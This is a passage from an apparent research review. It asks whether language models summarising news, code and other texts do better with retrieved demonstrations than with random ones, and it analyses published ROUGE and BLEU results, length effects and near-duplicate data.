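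The paper attributes the decline to the difficulty of using very long prompts. Imitation of XSum's bad references is unlikely to explain it, because ROUGE-L measures overlap with those references, so imitating them should raise the score. But the paper has no human ratings for these summaries, so the early gains might have come with more invented details, as they did with five demonstrations in 2023.

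### Do newer models still benefit?

The evidence from 2025 is mixed for small open models. Aly, Soliman and AbdelAziz (2025), in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models on Text Summarization Tasks*, gave six instruction-tuned models 2,000 CNN/DailyMail articles. They tried five instructions without demonstrations, then a single instruction with one to seven demonstrations. These are the ROUGE-1 scores:

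| Model | Worst instruction | Best instruction | 1 demonstration | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 31.7 | 36.7 | 21.8 | 33.7 | 27.6 | 28.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29.0 | 37.6 | 35.9 | 32.6 | 34.4 | 39.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.1 | 37.9 | 36.3 | 32.4 | 34.0 | 39.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 29.4 | 38.2 | 38.3 | 29.8 | 33.1 | 41.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 36.1 | 37.4 | 32.5 | 36.0 | 35.9 | 34.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 33.9 | 37.2 | 34.3 | 37.5 | 37.1 | 36.6 |

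The table only partly supports Aly and colleagues' conclusion that demonstrations improved performance in most cases. Compared with the best instruction, seven demonstrations raise the Llama models' scores by 1.5 to 2.8 points but lower Gemma's by 8.3. Llama 2's context window also holds only about 4,000 tokens, and seven average articles with their summaries would take about 6,600, so its prompts must have contained unusually short or shortened articles.

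Rewording the instruction made as much difference as adding demonstrations. The largest Llama model scored 8.8 points higher with the best instruction, which asked for two sentences, than with the worst, which asked for a "concise and comprehensive summary". Much of that gain probably came from the length limit.

Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, tested stronger models on 100 texts from each of eight datasets. GPT-4.1 is an instruction-tuned model, while o1, o3 and GPT-5 are reasoning models, which work through a problem internally before they answer. Each score is the average of three ROUGE measures, given first without demonstrations and then with two. SAMSum is a dataset of chat conversations.

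| Model | CNN/DailyMail | Reddit | SAMSum | All eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.3 → 23.4 | 12.8 → 16.1 | 26.9 → 31.6 | 19.2 → 21.6 |
| o1 | 21.1 → 21.5 | 12.7 → 15.8 | 23.5 → 25.5 | 18.0 → 19.2 |
| o3 | 18.5 → 18.3 | 11.0 → 12.6 | 22.0 → 22.7 | 16.5 → 17.2 |
| GPT-5 | 19.6 → 19.8 | 12.5 → 14.5 | 23.5 → 25.6 | 17.0 → 18.4 |

Two demonstrations helped GPT-4.1 on every dataset. The reasoning models gained less on average, and on CNN/DailyMail their scores hardly changed.

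Length could explain much of GPT-4.1's gain from demonstrations. The instruction asked for a concise summary but gave no target length. Without demonstrations, GPT-4.1's summaries were 21 per cent as long as the article on CNN/DailyMail and 64 per cent as long as the conversation on SAMSum, compared with about 8 and 20 per cent for the reference summaries. The gain was also largest on SAMSum. But GPT-5's CNN/DailyMail summaries were even longer, at 26 per cent, and demonstrations barely raised its score. Either GPT-5 did not adopt the length of the demonstrations, or length is only part of the explanation. Yuan and Zhang report lengths only for the prompts without demonstrations, so we can't tell which from their data.

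*Considering Length Diversity in Retrieval-Augmented Summarization* (2025) tested the effect of length more directly, using demonstrations chosen at random among those with summaries of a given length. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 6.8 words on average when the demonstrations had 5-word summaries, 10.6 when they had 10-word summaries, and 16.3 when they had 20-word summaries. Its ROUGE-1 score ranged from 67.7 to 75.5 depending on the length, and Llama 2 13B's ranged from 68.1 to 76.1. Changing only the summary length in random demonstrations moved the score by about 8 points, far more than retrieval did on CNN/DailyMail.

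An instruction can convey some of this information. The tuned GPT-3 in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* wrote the requested number of sentences 98 per cent of the time. Word counts were less reliable, and Zhang and colleagues had to ask a model from the same series for 25 words to get about 50. A sentence count also doesn't determine how long the summary will be. In *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization* (2025), one-sentence summaries averaged 50.3 words, more than twice the length of an XSum reference, which any demonstration from XSum would correct.

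A fair test of what else demonstrations contribute would compare them with an instruction that states the typical length and style of the references. It would also need human ratings, because a higher ROUGE score does not reliably mean a better summary. Yuan and Zhang had two PhD students rate summaries from three of their datasets for conciseness, completeness and faithfulness. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 tied at 4.02 out of 5 overall, although GPT-5's ROUGE scores on those datasets were about 3 to 6 points lower. The students rated GPT-5's summaries as more complete and more faithful, but much less concise.

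## Summarising code, where the comment usually comes first

A function's comment summarises what the code does in a sentence or so, and public code repositories pair millions of functions with comments. In most languages the comment comes before the function, whereas a prompt for code summarisation gives the function and asks for the comment. If random demonstrations work on news because summaries follow articles in the pretraining corpus, they should work less well on code.

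Li and colleagues tested GPT-Neo on four programming languages, and most of the scores seem to fit:

| Demonstrations chosen by | Java | Python | PHP | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6.7 | 7.9 | 18.9 | 27.3 |
| BM25 | 11.7 | 9.7 | 23.6 | 30.4 |
| Sentence-BERT | 15.1 | 13.7 | 22.0 | 28.3 |
| EPR | 17.4 | 17.4 | 30.2 | 30.5 |
| UDR | 25.2 | 22.3 | 33.2 | 29.4 |

UDR, a trained retriever, nearly quadruples the score from random demonstrations on Java and nearly triples it on Python. On Go it adds only 2.1 points, less than BM25 does.

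### BLEU and its versions

These scores are BLEU, which the translation studies also used. Where ROUGE usually balances recall and precision, BLEU starts from precision alone. For each length *n*, it takes the share of the output's *n*-word sequences that also occur in the reference, *p*ₙ, and combines the shares:

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\ e^{1-r/c}\right)\left(\prod_{n=1}^{N} p_n\right)^{1/N}$$

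*r* is the length of the reference and *c* is the length of the output. The first factor lowers the score of outputs that are too short. *N* is 4 in BLEU-4, the usual version, and 1 in BLEU-1, which Li and colleagues used for code.

Suppose the reference comment is "Plays previous video in playlist" and the model writes "Plays the previous video in your playlist". Five of the output's seven words match, so BLEU-1 is 0.71. Two of its six word pairs match, as does one of its five three-word sequences, but none of its four four-word sequences do. BLEU-4 is therefore zero, although the comment is right. Many versions of BLEU-4 avoid this by adding a small amount to the counts. Adding one to the top and bottom of each fraction after the first gives 0.38.

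Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization*, scored the same outputs with six versions of BLEU that earlier papers had used. One model's scores ranged from 12.1 to 40.2, partly because of bugs in a popular software package. This makes BLEU scores hard to compare across papers, though comparisons within a paper are safer.

### Codex without demonstrations

In *Few-shot training LLMs for project-specific code-summarization*, Ahmed and Devanbu (2022) tested Codex, a model in the GPT-3 family that OpenAI trained on code from GitHub. They used 1,000 test functions in each of six languages and drew the demonstrations at random from the training set. Average BLEU-4 was 2.96 with no demonstrations, 6.22 with one and 21.22 with ten. On Java, five demonstrations gave 19.76, and fifteen did no better than ten. CodeT5, a smaller model fine-tuned on at least tens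 of thousands of functions per language, averaged 19.55, below Codex with ten demonstrations.

Ahmed and Devanbu attribute Codex's failure without demonstrations to the fact that comments usually come before code in source files, so the model was trained much more on writing code after a comment than on the reverse. They conclude that it needs a few examples to learn to put the comment second.

Ahmed and Devanbu's prompt suggests another explanation. It contained only the function and a marker that opens a comment in their layout but not in ordinary source files, with no written instruction. Without demonstrations, nothing in the prompt showed Codex what this marker meant or which closing marker they used to cut off the output, so it probably kept generating up to the limit of 50 tokens, which lowers precision. One demonstration shows both markers but raised the score by only 3.3 points,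 so the unusual layout may not be the whole problem.

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Summarizers*, instructed the same version of Codex to describe the function as an expert Java programmer. On Funcom, a large collection of Java functions with comments, BLEU was 21.2 without demonstrations and 33.4 with ten random ones. This relative gain is much smaller, but their version of BLEU appears to be lenient. They score the playlist comment above, one of their examples, at 73.1, which is close to its BLEU-1. A lenient version raises the scores of poor comments most, because almost any English sentence shares some words with the reference. ROUGE-L tripled between the same two conditions, from 25.2 to 76.1. The instruction probably helped, but Codex still needed demonstrations.

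Reversing the task would distinguish between the two explanations. If order is the problem, Codex should be able to write a function from a comment without demonstrations, even with the unfamiliar markers. If it fails at that too, the markers are at least part of the problem.

### Order in different languages

Python is a partial exception to the comment-first rule. Its docstring, the standard description of a function, comes after the line with the function's name and arguments but before the body. A model trained on Python therefore learns to predict a description from the name, which often contains much of the same information. If order matters most, demonstrations should help less for Python than for Java.

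The results give little support to the order account. Ahmed and Devanbu do not give zero-shot scores by language, but with ten demonstrations Codex scored 20.8 on Python and 21.9 on Java. With random demonstrations, GPT-Neo's scores are nearly as low on Python as on Java. PHP and Go normally put the comment before the whole function, as Java does, but GPT-Neo did far better on them than on Java. Raw scores are only a rough guide, because comments differ in length and style between languages. But the gain from retrieval is also large on Python and small on Go, the opposite of what the order account predicts.

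Go comments normally start with the function's name, which may explain Go's scores. For example, a comment in the sample prompt that Li and colleagues print begins "EnsureDead sets the Life of the subnet to Dead". Almost any Go demonstration shows this convention, and a model that follows it gets at least one matching word by copying the function's name. Random demonstrations can therefore be nearly as good as retrieved ones even when the summary comes first in the training text.

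One result does fit the explanation based on order. Ahmed and Devanbu mention InCoder, which other researchers built to fill gaps in code, and call its zero-shot results on Python "impressive", though fine-tuned models did better. Such a model can write a comment in its usual place while using the code that follows, much as HTLM filled in the title of a web page. A fair test would compare InCoder with a left-to-right model of the same size trained on the same data.

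### Near-copies in the prompt

Geng and colleagues also retrieved demonstrations, either by the words that two functions share or by embeddings. These are the Funcom scores, with the better of the two search methods in each row:

| Number of demonstrations | Random | Retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 39.2 |
| 5 | 27.4 | 44.9 |
| 10 | 33.4 | 65.9 |

A single similar function works better as a demonstration than ten random ones. In the playlist example, Codex wrote the incorrect comment "Plays the next song or video" when given a random demonstration. When given the retrieved function playFirstInQueue, with the comment "Play the first item in the audio queue", it wrote the correct comment. Geng and colleagues suggest that Codex learned from the demonstration that a word like "first" can come from the function's name, which would mean it took a small rule from the prompt.

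Other scores look more like the result of copying. For comments that state a property of a function, such as what makes it return true, ten retrieved demonstrations gave a BLEU score of 86.3, compared with 36.2 for random ones. This version of BLEU is generous, but Codex still probably couldn't have matched the developers' wording so closely unless the prompt often contained almost the same comment.

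Developers copy a great deal of code, so this is quite likely. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that more than half the files in a large sample appeared in more than one open-source project. They also found that about 20 per cent of TLC, the other dataset that Geng and colleagues used, consisted of exact duplicates. When they removed these from the test set, the score of Rencos, a retrieval-based model, fell from 46.8 to 29.8. CodeNN, which doesn't use retrieval, lost about as much, presumably because it had memorised some of the duplicates in training. Funcom's creators removed exact duplicates, but a copy with a few changed names would remain.

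The best check comes from Gao, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good In-context Demonstrations for Code Intelligence Tasks with LLMs?* They gave Codex four demonstrations on two Java datasets, CodeSearchNet and TLC. CodeSearchNet has no exact duplicates, and each project is entirely in either the training set or the test set. They removed the duplicates from TLC's test set, but functions from one project can still be in both sets.

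| Demonstrations | CodeSearchNet, BLEU-4 | CodeSearchNet, ROUGE-L | TLC, BLEU-4 | TLC, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 19.6 | 35.5 | 17.3 | 34.3 |
| Varied | 20.7 | 38.0 | 17.9 | 35.7 |
| BM25 | 22.4 | 38.3 | 37.0 | 51.4 |
| Sentence-BERT | 22.3 | 38.4 | 36.4 | 50.5 |

Retrieving demonstrations with BM25 adds 19.7 BLEU points on TLC but only 2.7 on CodeSearchNet. On CodeSearchNet, a single set of demonstrations chosen for diversity and used for every test function comes within half a point of retrieval on ROUGE-L. With a strong code model and a cleaner dataset, code summarisation starts to resemble news summarisation, even though the comment usually comes before the code.

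Scores are generally higher when the training and test sets share projects. In *Recommendations for Datasets for Source Code Summarization* (2019), a trained model scored 23.0 when functions from the same project could be in both sets and 17.4 when they could not. But this effect alone seems too weak to explain the gain on TLC. Ahmed and Devanbu replaced their ten random demonstrations with ten earlier functions from the test function's own project. The average across eight projects rose from 21.7 to 24.4, but more than half of that gain came from one Android library, which rose from 27.0 to 39.5. The other seven gained 1.2 points on average. So most of the gain on TLC probably comes from finding functions that closely resemble the test function.

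Retrieved demonstrations improved the comments as well as the scores, though by less. Replacing ten random demonstrations with ten retrieved ones nearly doubled BLEU on Funcom. When Geng and colleagues had six people with at least five years of Java experience rate comments for 100 functions from 1 to 5, the same change raised usefulness from 3.1 to 3.7 and adequacy, which measures how informative a comment is, from 3.5 to 3.8.

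### GPT-Neo's larger gains

Near-copies cannot explain most of UDR's gain on Java. Li and colleagues used a benchmark derived from CodeSearchNet that also removes duplicates and separates projects. Any remaining near-copies would share many words with the test function, so BM25 should find them too. But BM25 scored 11.7, while UDR scored 25.2.

UDR's advantage seems to come partly from examples with dissimilar comments. When Li and colleagues trained it without the step that searches the whole training set for new candidates, its Java score on a smaller test fell from 23.2 to 19.7. UDR's training also carried over to languages it hadn't been trained on, with scores of 19.6 on Ruby, compared with 9.2 for BM25, and 21.6 on JavaScript, compared with 12.7.

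GPT-Neo may often have failed to write a proper comment when the demonstrations were random. Even the wrong comment "Plays the next song or video" gets a BLEU-1 of 33, because two of its six words match the reference. An average of 6.7 is so low that many outputs may have been more code, repetition, or text that was far too long or too short. UDR may have found examples that prevented this, in which case much of its gain would come from better task recognition. Reading a few hundred outputs would show whether this is right.

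The same explanation would account for the much smaller effect of retrieval on Codex, which wrote reasonable comments with four random demonstrations. If it is right, the contrast between news and Java in Li and colleagues' results depends heavily on their choice of a small, general-purpose model.

### Newer models

Instruction-tuned models seem to need demonstrations less. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering*, tested GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini on code summarisation and two other programming tasks. Prompting techniques developed for earlier models, including few-shot prompts, often helped less than before and sometimes made the results worse. For o1-mini, a simple zero-shot prompt beat most of them. *Source Code Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) compared five techniques, including few-shot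 prompts, and concluded that the more advanced techniques may not beat a plain instruction.

A more recent review, *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (Farjana, Cheng and Mastropaolo, 2026), is more favourable to demonstrations. It reports that they can improve comments substantially, and that zero-shot comments often lack detail and miss a project's own terms. It also notes that most studies rely on word-overlap scores, so some of the reported gains may come only from matching the length and style of the references.

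No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared zero-shot prompts, random demonstrations and retrieved demonstrations for code summarisation on current models. Researchers still routinely include demonstrations. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026), for instance, adds two random ones to its prompts for one-sentence summaries. Running the same prompts without the demonstrations would be an easy way to find out what they contribute.

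## Other comparisons of random and retrieved demonstrations

If a format prior explains why retrieved demonstrations hardly beat random ones on summarisation, the two should perform about equally on any task where pretraining text often puts that kind of output after that kind of input, and retrieval should win on other tasks. *Learning to Retrieve In-Context Examples for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and Wei, 2023) contains the largest apparent exception. Retrieval beat random choice by more than 11 points on a group of three datasets labelled "Summarize".

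### A large gain on "summarisation"

Wang and colleagues trained a retriever in much the same way as Rubin and colleagues, with one extra step. LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, ranked 100 candidate demonstrations. A second model, which was given the correct output, learned to reproduce this ranking, and the retriever then learned to imitate the second model without being given the correct output. The test prompts contained eight demonstrations.

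| Dataset | None | Random | BM25 | Trained retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AESLC (ROUGE-L) | 5.8 | 19.4 | 26.8 | 27.3 |
| AGNews (accuracy) | 31.5 | 67.4 | 90.6 | 93.5 |
| Gigaword (ROUGE-L) | 15.3 | 30.0 | 32.7 | 32.5 |
| Average | 17.5 | 38.9 | 50.0 | 51.1 |

AGNews is a classification task, not a summarisation task. The model labels a news item as world affairs, sports, business or technology. For a test item about holiday shoppers and Wal-Mart, the retriever's top result was an item about disappointing Thanksgiving sales at Wal-Mart, labelled "Business", which was also the correct answer for the test item. The model can copy such a label, as it can with film reviews. AGNews accounts for 70 per cent of the total gap between random choice and BM25 across the three datasets. The gap averages 5 points on the other two.

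AESLC pairs emails with their subject lines, and Gigaword pairs the opening of a news story with its headline. Neither dataset involves condensing a full article.

The random baseline could also be unfair. All the retrievers searched a joint pool of 6.3 million training examples from every task, and the paper does not say whether the random demonstrations came from this pool or from the training set of the task being tested. If they came from the pool, most would have been examples of a different task.

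The scores on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, make this unlikely. SQuAD examples make up 1.4 per cent of the pool, so eight random draws would include one only about one time in nine. Yet random demonstrations raised the share of exactly right answers from 2.1 to 64.1 per cent, above BM25's 61.2. The random demonstrations almost certainly came from the same dataset as the test example wherever possible. One dataset, WSC273, has no training examples, so its demonstrations must have come from elsewhere. The average for the "Summarize" group varied by only about 0.1 points over three random runs, so luck is not the explanation either.

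### Short outputs and near-copies

Random demonstrations already show a dataset's style, such as Gigaword's clipped, lower-case headlines. They raise the score by about 14 points on both AESLC and Gigaword. Much of this gain probably comes from better output length. LLaMA-7B could write up to 64 tokens, and a base model with no example to follow will often use them all, which sharply lowers precision when the reference is a four-word subject line.

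Near-copies might explain the further gain from retrieval, which house style can't. One Gigaword test item, about currency trading in London before Easter, has the headline "london forex market stable as market waits for easter us data". The top retrieved demonstration was a story about the same market on another day, headlined "dollar stable in london as market waits for us inflation data". Each headline has 11 words, and they share 7 in the same order. A model that simply copied the retrieved headline would get a ROUGE-L of 64, about twice the dataset average.

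Such close matches can't be very common or very helpful on Gigaword, because BM25 gains only 2.7 points there, even with two million training headlines to search.

AESLC is the real exception, with a gap of 7.4 points. Its emails come from one company, Enron, whose staff presumably sent the same reports every week and replied to each other under the same subject line, so a similar email may have almost the right subject. Very little copying would produce this gap. If the output and the reference each have four words, one more matching word adds 25 points, so 7.4 points is about one extra word in every three or four emails. The paper shows no retrieved emails, but anyone with the data could test this explanation by scoring the retrieved subject lines against the reference.

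Neither dataset is a good test of the format prior that Li, Lv and colleagues proposed, because subject lines and headlines normally come before the text. Even if retrieval helps on AESLC, models could still have a strong prior for longer summaries that follow an article.

### Small gains without an obvious prior

The evidence for the other half of the prediction is weaker. Wang and colleagues also tested three datasets in which the model turns data into sentences. In CommonGen, the model writes a sentence containing given words. In DART and E2E, it writes from structured facts, such as a restaurant's name, price range and type of food. The web has many restaurant descriptions, but few follow a list of labelled facts.

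| Dataset | None | Random | BM25 | Trained retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonGen | 19.2 | 36.3 | 37.6 | 37.7 |
| DART | 22.9 | 52.0 | 55.9 | 57.2 |
| E2E | 34.6 | 52.7 | 54.5 | 54.7 |
| HellaSwag | 71.5 | 73.9 | 74.9 | 75.5 |

BM25 beats random choice by 1.3 to 3.9 points on the first three datasets, about the same as on Gigaword. On E2E, Sentence-BERT does worse than random choice, scoring 50.2. These tasks also resemble summarisation in that the test input contains everything the output should say, and any example shows what to do with it.

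The results on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, are closer to what a strong prior would produce. Pretraining trains a model to choose likely continuations, and the score without demonstrations is within 4 points of the best score. But the model only ranks the answers it is given, so it can't lose points by rambling, as it can on the other three datasets.

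On SQuAD, the trained retriever scored 57.3, nearly 7 points below randomly chosen demonstrations. Many SQuAD questions share a passage, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the retriever often filled the prompt with examples that were too similar.

### Meetings, chats and research papers

Smaller studies have compared selection methods on other kinds of summary. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Long-Context Scaling of Large Language Models*, adapted Llama 2 to handle longer inputs without further training and called the result ChunkLlama2. One of their tests was QMSum, where the model summarises what a meeting transcript contains on a given question. They used one demonstration, picked at random or for having the highest or lowest BM25 score. They ran the same comparison with two demonstrations on Qasper (questions about research papers) and QuALITY (multiple-choice questions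 about long texts). Each cell gives the score for the 7-billion-parameter model, then the 13-billion one:

| Demonstrations | QMSum | Qasper | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar | 15.0, 15.6 | 27.3, 28.5 | 33.9, 46.2 |
| Random | 14.7, 15.2 | 28.2, 29.3 | 35.6, 47.9 |
| Least similar | 14.3, 15.5 | 28.4, 29.0 | 35.9, 47.5 |

QMSum is weak evidence that random demonstrations match retrieved ones, although the two appear to tie on it. The score, which combines three ROUGE measures, is not very sensitive. With random demonstrations, going from 7 to 70 billion parameters raises it only from 14.7 to 16.0. Most QMSum inputs also exceeded the limit of 16,384 tokens, and An and colleagues cut long prompts from the beginning, where the demonstration is. In many cases the model probably received only the end of the demonstration, or none of it.

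On both question-answering datasets, the most similar examples gave the worst results for both models. An and colleagues suggest the model copies the answer from a similar example, which is usually wrong for the new question. The same kind of distraction may have hurt BM25 on CNN/DailyMail. The losses here are small, though, at 0.8 to 1.7 points.

*Demonstration Notebook* (Tang and Dong, 2024) reports ROUGE scores for Llama 3 8B on SAMSum, a dataset of chat conversations. The model scored 32.8 with no demonstrations, 33.4 with random ones and 35.8 with ones that the paper's method selected. The first two scores are what a format prior predicts, but the third suggests that the right demonstrations can still help.

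Tang and Dong trained a small network to match demonstrations to new inputs, rather than selecting them by similarity. To get its training data, they tried various demonstrations on training inputs and recorded which ones led to a good output, which for summaries meant a ROUGE score above a threshold. On maths problems, the questions that a demonstration helped with were sometimes far from it in embedding space. A similarity search could therefore miss good demonstrations, but the 2.4-point gain has another possible source. The method builds its demonstrations from the model's own successful outputs, so they may have been better than the random ones for every conversation. Giving each conversation a random demonstration from the same collection would show how much the matching contributes.

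Research papers offer a third kind of summary. Xiang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Highlights for Academic Paper Via Prompt-based Learning*, had GPT-3.5 turn abstracts into the short bullet points that some journals print as highlights. The model dates from 2023, although the paper is recent. These are the ROUGE-1 scores:

| Demonstrations chosen by | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
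| Random choice | 37.2 | 36.9 | 37.2 | 37.7 |
| Embeddings | 36.0 | 36.0 | 36.3 | 37.7 |
| Shared word sequences | 37.6 | 38.2 | 37.0 | 37.2 |

Xiang and colleagues recommend choosing demonstrations by shared word sequences for more stable results, but they have little evidence for this. In four runs with a single random demonstration on one of their datasets, the score ranged from 36.1 to 39.0, a larger gap than between any two methods in the table. The wording of the instruction mattered even more, with the best of nine prompts beating the worst by 5.3 points on computer science papers without demonstrations.

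It is also unclear which dataset the comparison used. The paper names the computer science one, but the score for one random demonstration is identical, on all three ROUGE measures, to the average for a smaller dataset of AI papers. One random demonstration scored 1.2 points below the best prompt without any if the label is right, but 3.1 points above it if the scores are for the AI papers. The results therefore show that searching for similar demonstrations made little difference, but not whether GPT-3.5 needed demonstrations.

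### Getting more from the same examples

Do, Han and colleagues (2026) report the most recent results on summarisation with retrieved examples in *ConRAS*, but do not include a random baseline. They started with the nearest neighbours of the test input and added several worse summaries of each example, ranked from best to worst, and a sentence explaining the order.

With one retrieved example on CNN/DailyMail, this raised ROUGE-1 from 36.5 to 38.5 for Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.8 to 2.1 points for three smaller models. The example article was the same in both conditions, so the improvement came from how the prompt presented it. The gain was larger than UDR's over random choice on the same dataset, though the models and ROUGE measure were different.

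Most of their other tests were on shortening single sentences. In the largest dataset, a program had made the reference summaries by deleting words from the original, and some were odd, such as "Luis Suarez bit an opponent's arm, then scored." Do and colleagues compared nearest neighbours with a method called MMR, which trades some similarity for variety. MMR scored 1.2 to 2.5 ROUGE-1 points higher for four of the five models. But people who rated 100 outputs from one of these models found the nearest-neighbour summaries more informative, at 2.48 out of 3 compared with 2.23.

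### Reasoning and synthetic training data

Random examples also do about as well as relevant ones on tasks quite unlike summarising. In *Relevant or Random*, Qin, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied a technique in which the model writes its own examples before it solves a problem. They asked GPT-3.5 to write either problems relevant to the one at hand or various kinds of irrelevant ones. They tested it on school maths problems from GSM8K, competition problems from MATH, and a collection of difficult tasks called BIG-Bench Hard, for which the scores are averages over five tasks, mostly logic puzzles.

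| Examples | GSM8K | MATH | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 71.5 | 33.3 | 63.2 |
| Random, same type of problem | 75.1 | 36.3 | 60.4 |
| Random, other types | 76.3 | 34.1 | 56.4 |
| Biology questions | 75.3 | 34.6 | 61.7 |

GPT-3.5 did better on maths when its example was a question about photosynthesis than when it was a similar maths problem. Qin and colleagues traced this to errors in the relevant examples, rather than to the model not needing examples. When they checked 50 of the examples that GPT-3.5 wrote for MATH, 62 per cent of the relevant ones had correct solutions, compared with 86 per cent of the random maths problems. Relevant examples tended to be harder, so the model got more of them wrong.

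They then moved the examples into an ordinary few-shot prompt and replaced the solutions with mostly correct ones from GPT-4. On MATH, the score with relevant examples rose from 37.0 to 44.4, while the score with random maths problems rose only from 39.2 to 40.0. Errors in the relevant examples had hidden the benefit of relevance, though with 500 test problems, some of this difference could be chance. On GSM8K, the two types of example still scored about the same after the correction, at 75.2 and 75.6, so the model may not need relevant examples there.

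Demonstrations retrieved from a dataset normally have correct answers, so this problem does not directly apply, except in cases like XSum's unfaithful reference summaries. But if demonstrations similar to the test input also tend to have some other flaw, such as unusual length, that flaw could cancel out the benefit of similarity in the same way.

In *Use Random Selection for Now*, Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2025) had three language models write or paraphrase training texts for seven classification datasets, then trained a small classifier on the results. They compared choosing the prompt's examples at random with eight other selection methods and with using no examples, in 63 combinations of dataset, model and random seed. When the test data came from the same source as the examples, random choice gave the best classifier in 20 cases, more than any other method. Selection by similarity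 came second with 16, and prompts without examples were never best.

A format prior doesn't explain this result well, because the models did benefit from having examples. A classifier also has different needs from a reader of a summary. Its training data should be varied, and examples that all resemble each other may make the generated texts too uniform. On test data from other sources, a method that deliberately picks dissimilar examples won most often, in 14 cases, while random choice won in only 6. Win counts are a poor measure of how large the gains were, but Cegin and colleagues describe the gains over the baselines as marginal.

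### Similar examples and useful examples

*Similar Is Not Useful* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) separates the similarity of demonstrations from their usefulness most clearly. It tested a model that controls a simulated robot arm in tasks such as putting a wine bottle on a rack. The model takes camera images, an instruction and frames from recorded demonstrations of the task as input. Each task had 20 recordings, and the researchers varied which five the model could draw on.

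To measure usefulness, they put together 60 random sets of five recordings for each task and had the robot attempt the task ten times with each set. They then estimated the value of each recording with a regression:

$$\hat{\varphi} = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

Each row of *X* records which recordings were in a set, *y* contains the success rates, both measured relative to their averages, and λ = 1 keeps the estimates from becoming extreme. A recording gets a high value if the robot succeeded more often with sets that included it. The researchers then tested the best and worst five from new starting positions, 760 attempts for each method across 19 tasks:

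| Set of five recordings | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Most useful | 66.4% |
| Most similar to the test scene | 55.7% |
| Random | 55.5% |
| Least useful | 43.8% |

The similar and random sets are almost tied. Before rounding, the difference is 0.1 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.2 to 4.5. Li, Zhao and colleagues' other comparisons show that the recordings do matter, although the tie alone could have suggested that the robot already knew the tasks. The most useful set beats the most similar one by 10.8 points and the least useful one by 22.6. With recordings of a different task, success fell from 87.9 to 1.7 per cent on the tasks from the model's training and from 26.2 to 0.6 per cent on others.

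Visual similarity was good for identifying the task when the tasks looked different, but within a task it had almost no relation to success (the average rank correlation was 0.10). Even in the random condition, the model picked the four most similar frames from its five recordings at every step, so the test compares ways of choosing the recordings and can't show how the robot would do without any similarity search. The advantage of useful recordings over similar ones disappeared when the sets contained ten recordings instead of five.

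Shu and Du (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Demonstration Selection Algorithms for In-Context Learning*, found a similar pattern with text. On SWAG, where a model picks the most likely continuation of a scene, Llama 3 8B scored 31.8 per cent with eight random examples, 36.7 with similar ones and 66.8 with UPRISE, a retriever trained on what helps a language model. Some of that lead may come from the set-up, since the low scores may reflect a poor prompt format or way of reading off the answer. In Wang and colleagues' test, the older LLaMA-7B scored 73.9 with random examples on HellaSwag, a harder successor to SWAG.

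### What a tie can mean

Let *u*(*d*,*x*) be the improvement that demonstration *d* brings on input *x*, compared with a prompt that has no demonstrations. A tie between similar and random demonstrations means that

$$\mathbb{E}[u(d,x) \mid d \text{ similar to } x] \approx \mathbb{E}[u(d,x) \mid d \text{ random}]$$

The format-activation claim is much stronger because it requires *u*(*d*,*x*) to be close to zero for nearly every demonstration of the task. The averages can be equal even when some demonstrations help a lot and others do harm, as long as similarity doesn't predict which ones help. This happened with the robot. A tie is therefore weak evidence for a format prior unless the score without demonstrations is also close and demonstrations chosen for usefulness do no better.

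Some of this evidence exists for CNN/DailyMail. A poor selection rule could explain why BM25 failed, but UDR, which was trained on which demonstrations helped GPT-Neo, gained only 0.4 points. Either few demonstrations were much more useful than random ones, or a retriever can't identify useful articles from their text.

Repeating the robot experiment on summaries would be easy and would help decide between these possibilities. Researchers could give a model 60 random sets of demonstrations, estimate each demonstration's value from the ROUGE scores, and compare the best and worst ones on new articles. If these also scored about the same, the choice of demonstrations would have little effect on average. If the best ones scored higher, the choice would matter even though similarity is a bad guide. However, this method finds demonstrations that are good for a whole dataset, so it could miss ones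 that help with only a few articles.

The table compares the size of each gap with the expected prior. The second column is a rough judgement of how often that kind of output follows that kind of input in web text. Gaps are in points, and a positive number means similar demonstrations did better than random ones.

| Task | Expected prior | Gap | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email subject lines (AESLC) | Weak, as the subject comes first | +7.4 | Near-copies of the right subject line |
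| Headlines (Gigaword) | Weak, as the headline comes first | +2.7 | Occasional near-copies |
| News topics (AGNews) | Moderate | +23.2 | Labels that the model can copy |
| Sentences from data (CommonGen, DART, E2E) | Weak | +1.3 to +3.9 | Any example shows the format, and the input holds the content |
| Plausible continuations (HellaSwag) | Strong | +1.0 | The model can already do the task |
| Meeting summaries (QMSum) | Moderate | +0.3 to +0.4 | Cut-off demonstrations and an insensitive score |
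| Chat summaries (SAMSum) | Moderate | Not tested; +2.4 for trained selection | Better matching or better demonstrations |
| Highlights of papers | Moderate | −1.1 to +1.4 | Differences within the noise |
| Questions on long texts (Qasper, QuALITY) | Weak | −0.8 to −1.7 | Copying of wrong answers |
| Maths with self-written examples | Strong | −3.0 to −3.6 | More errors in relevant examples |
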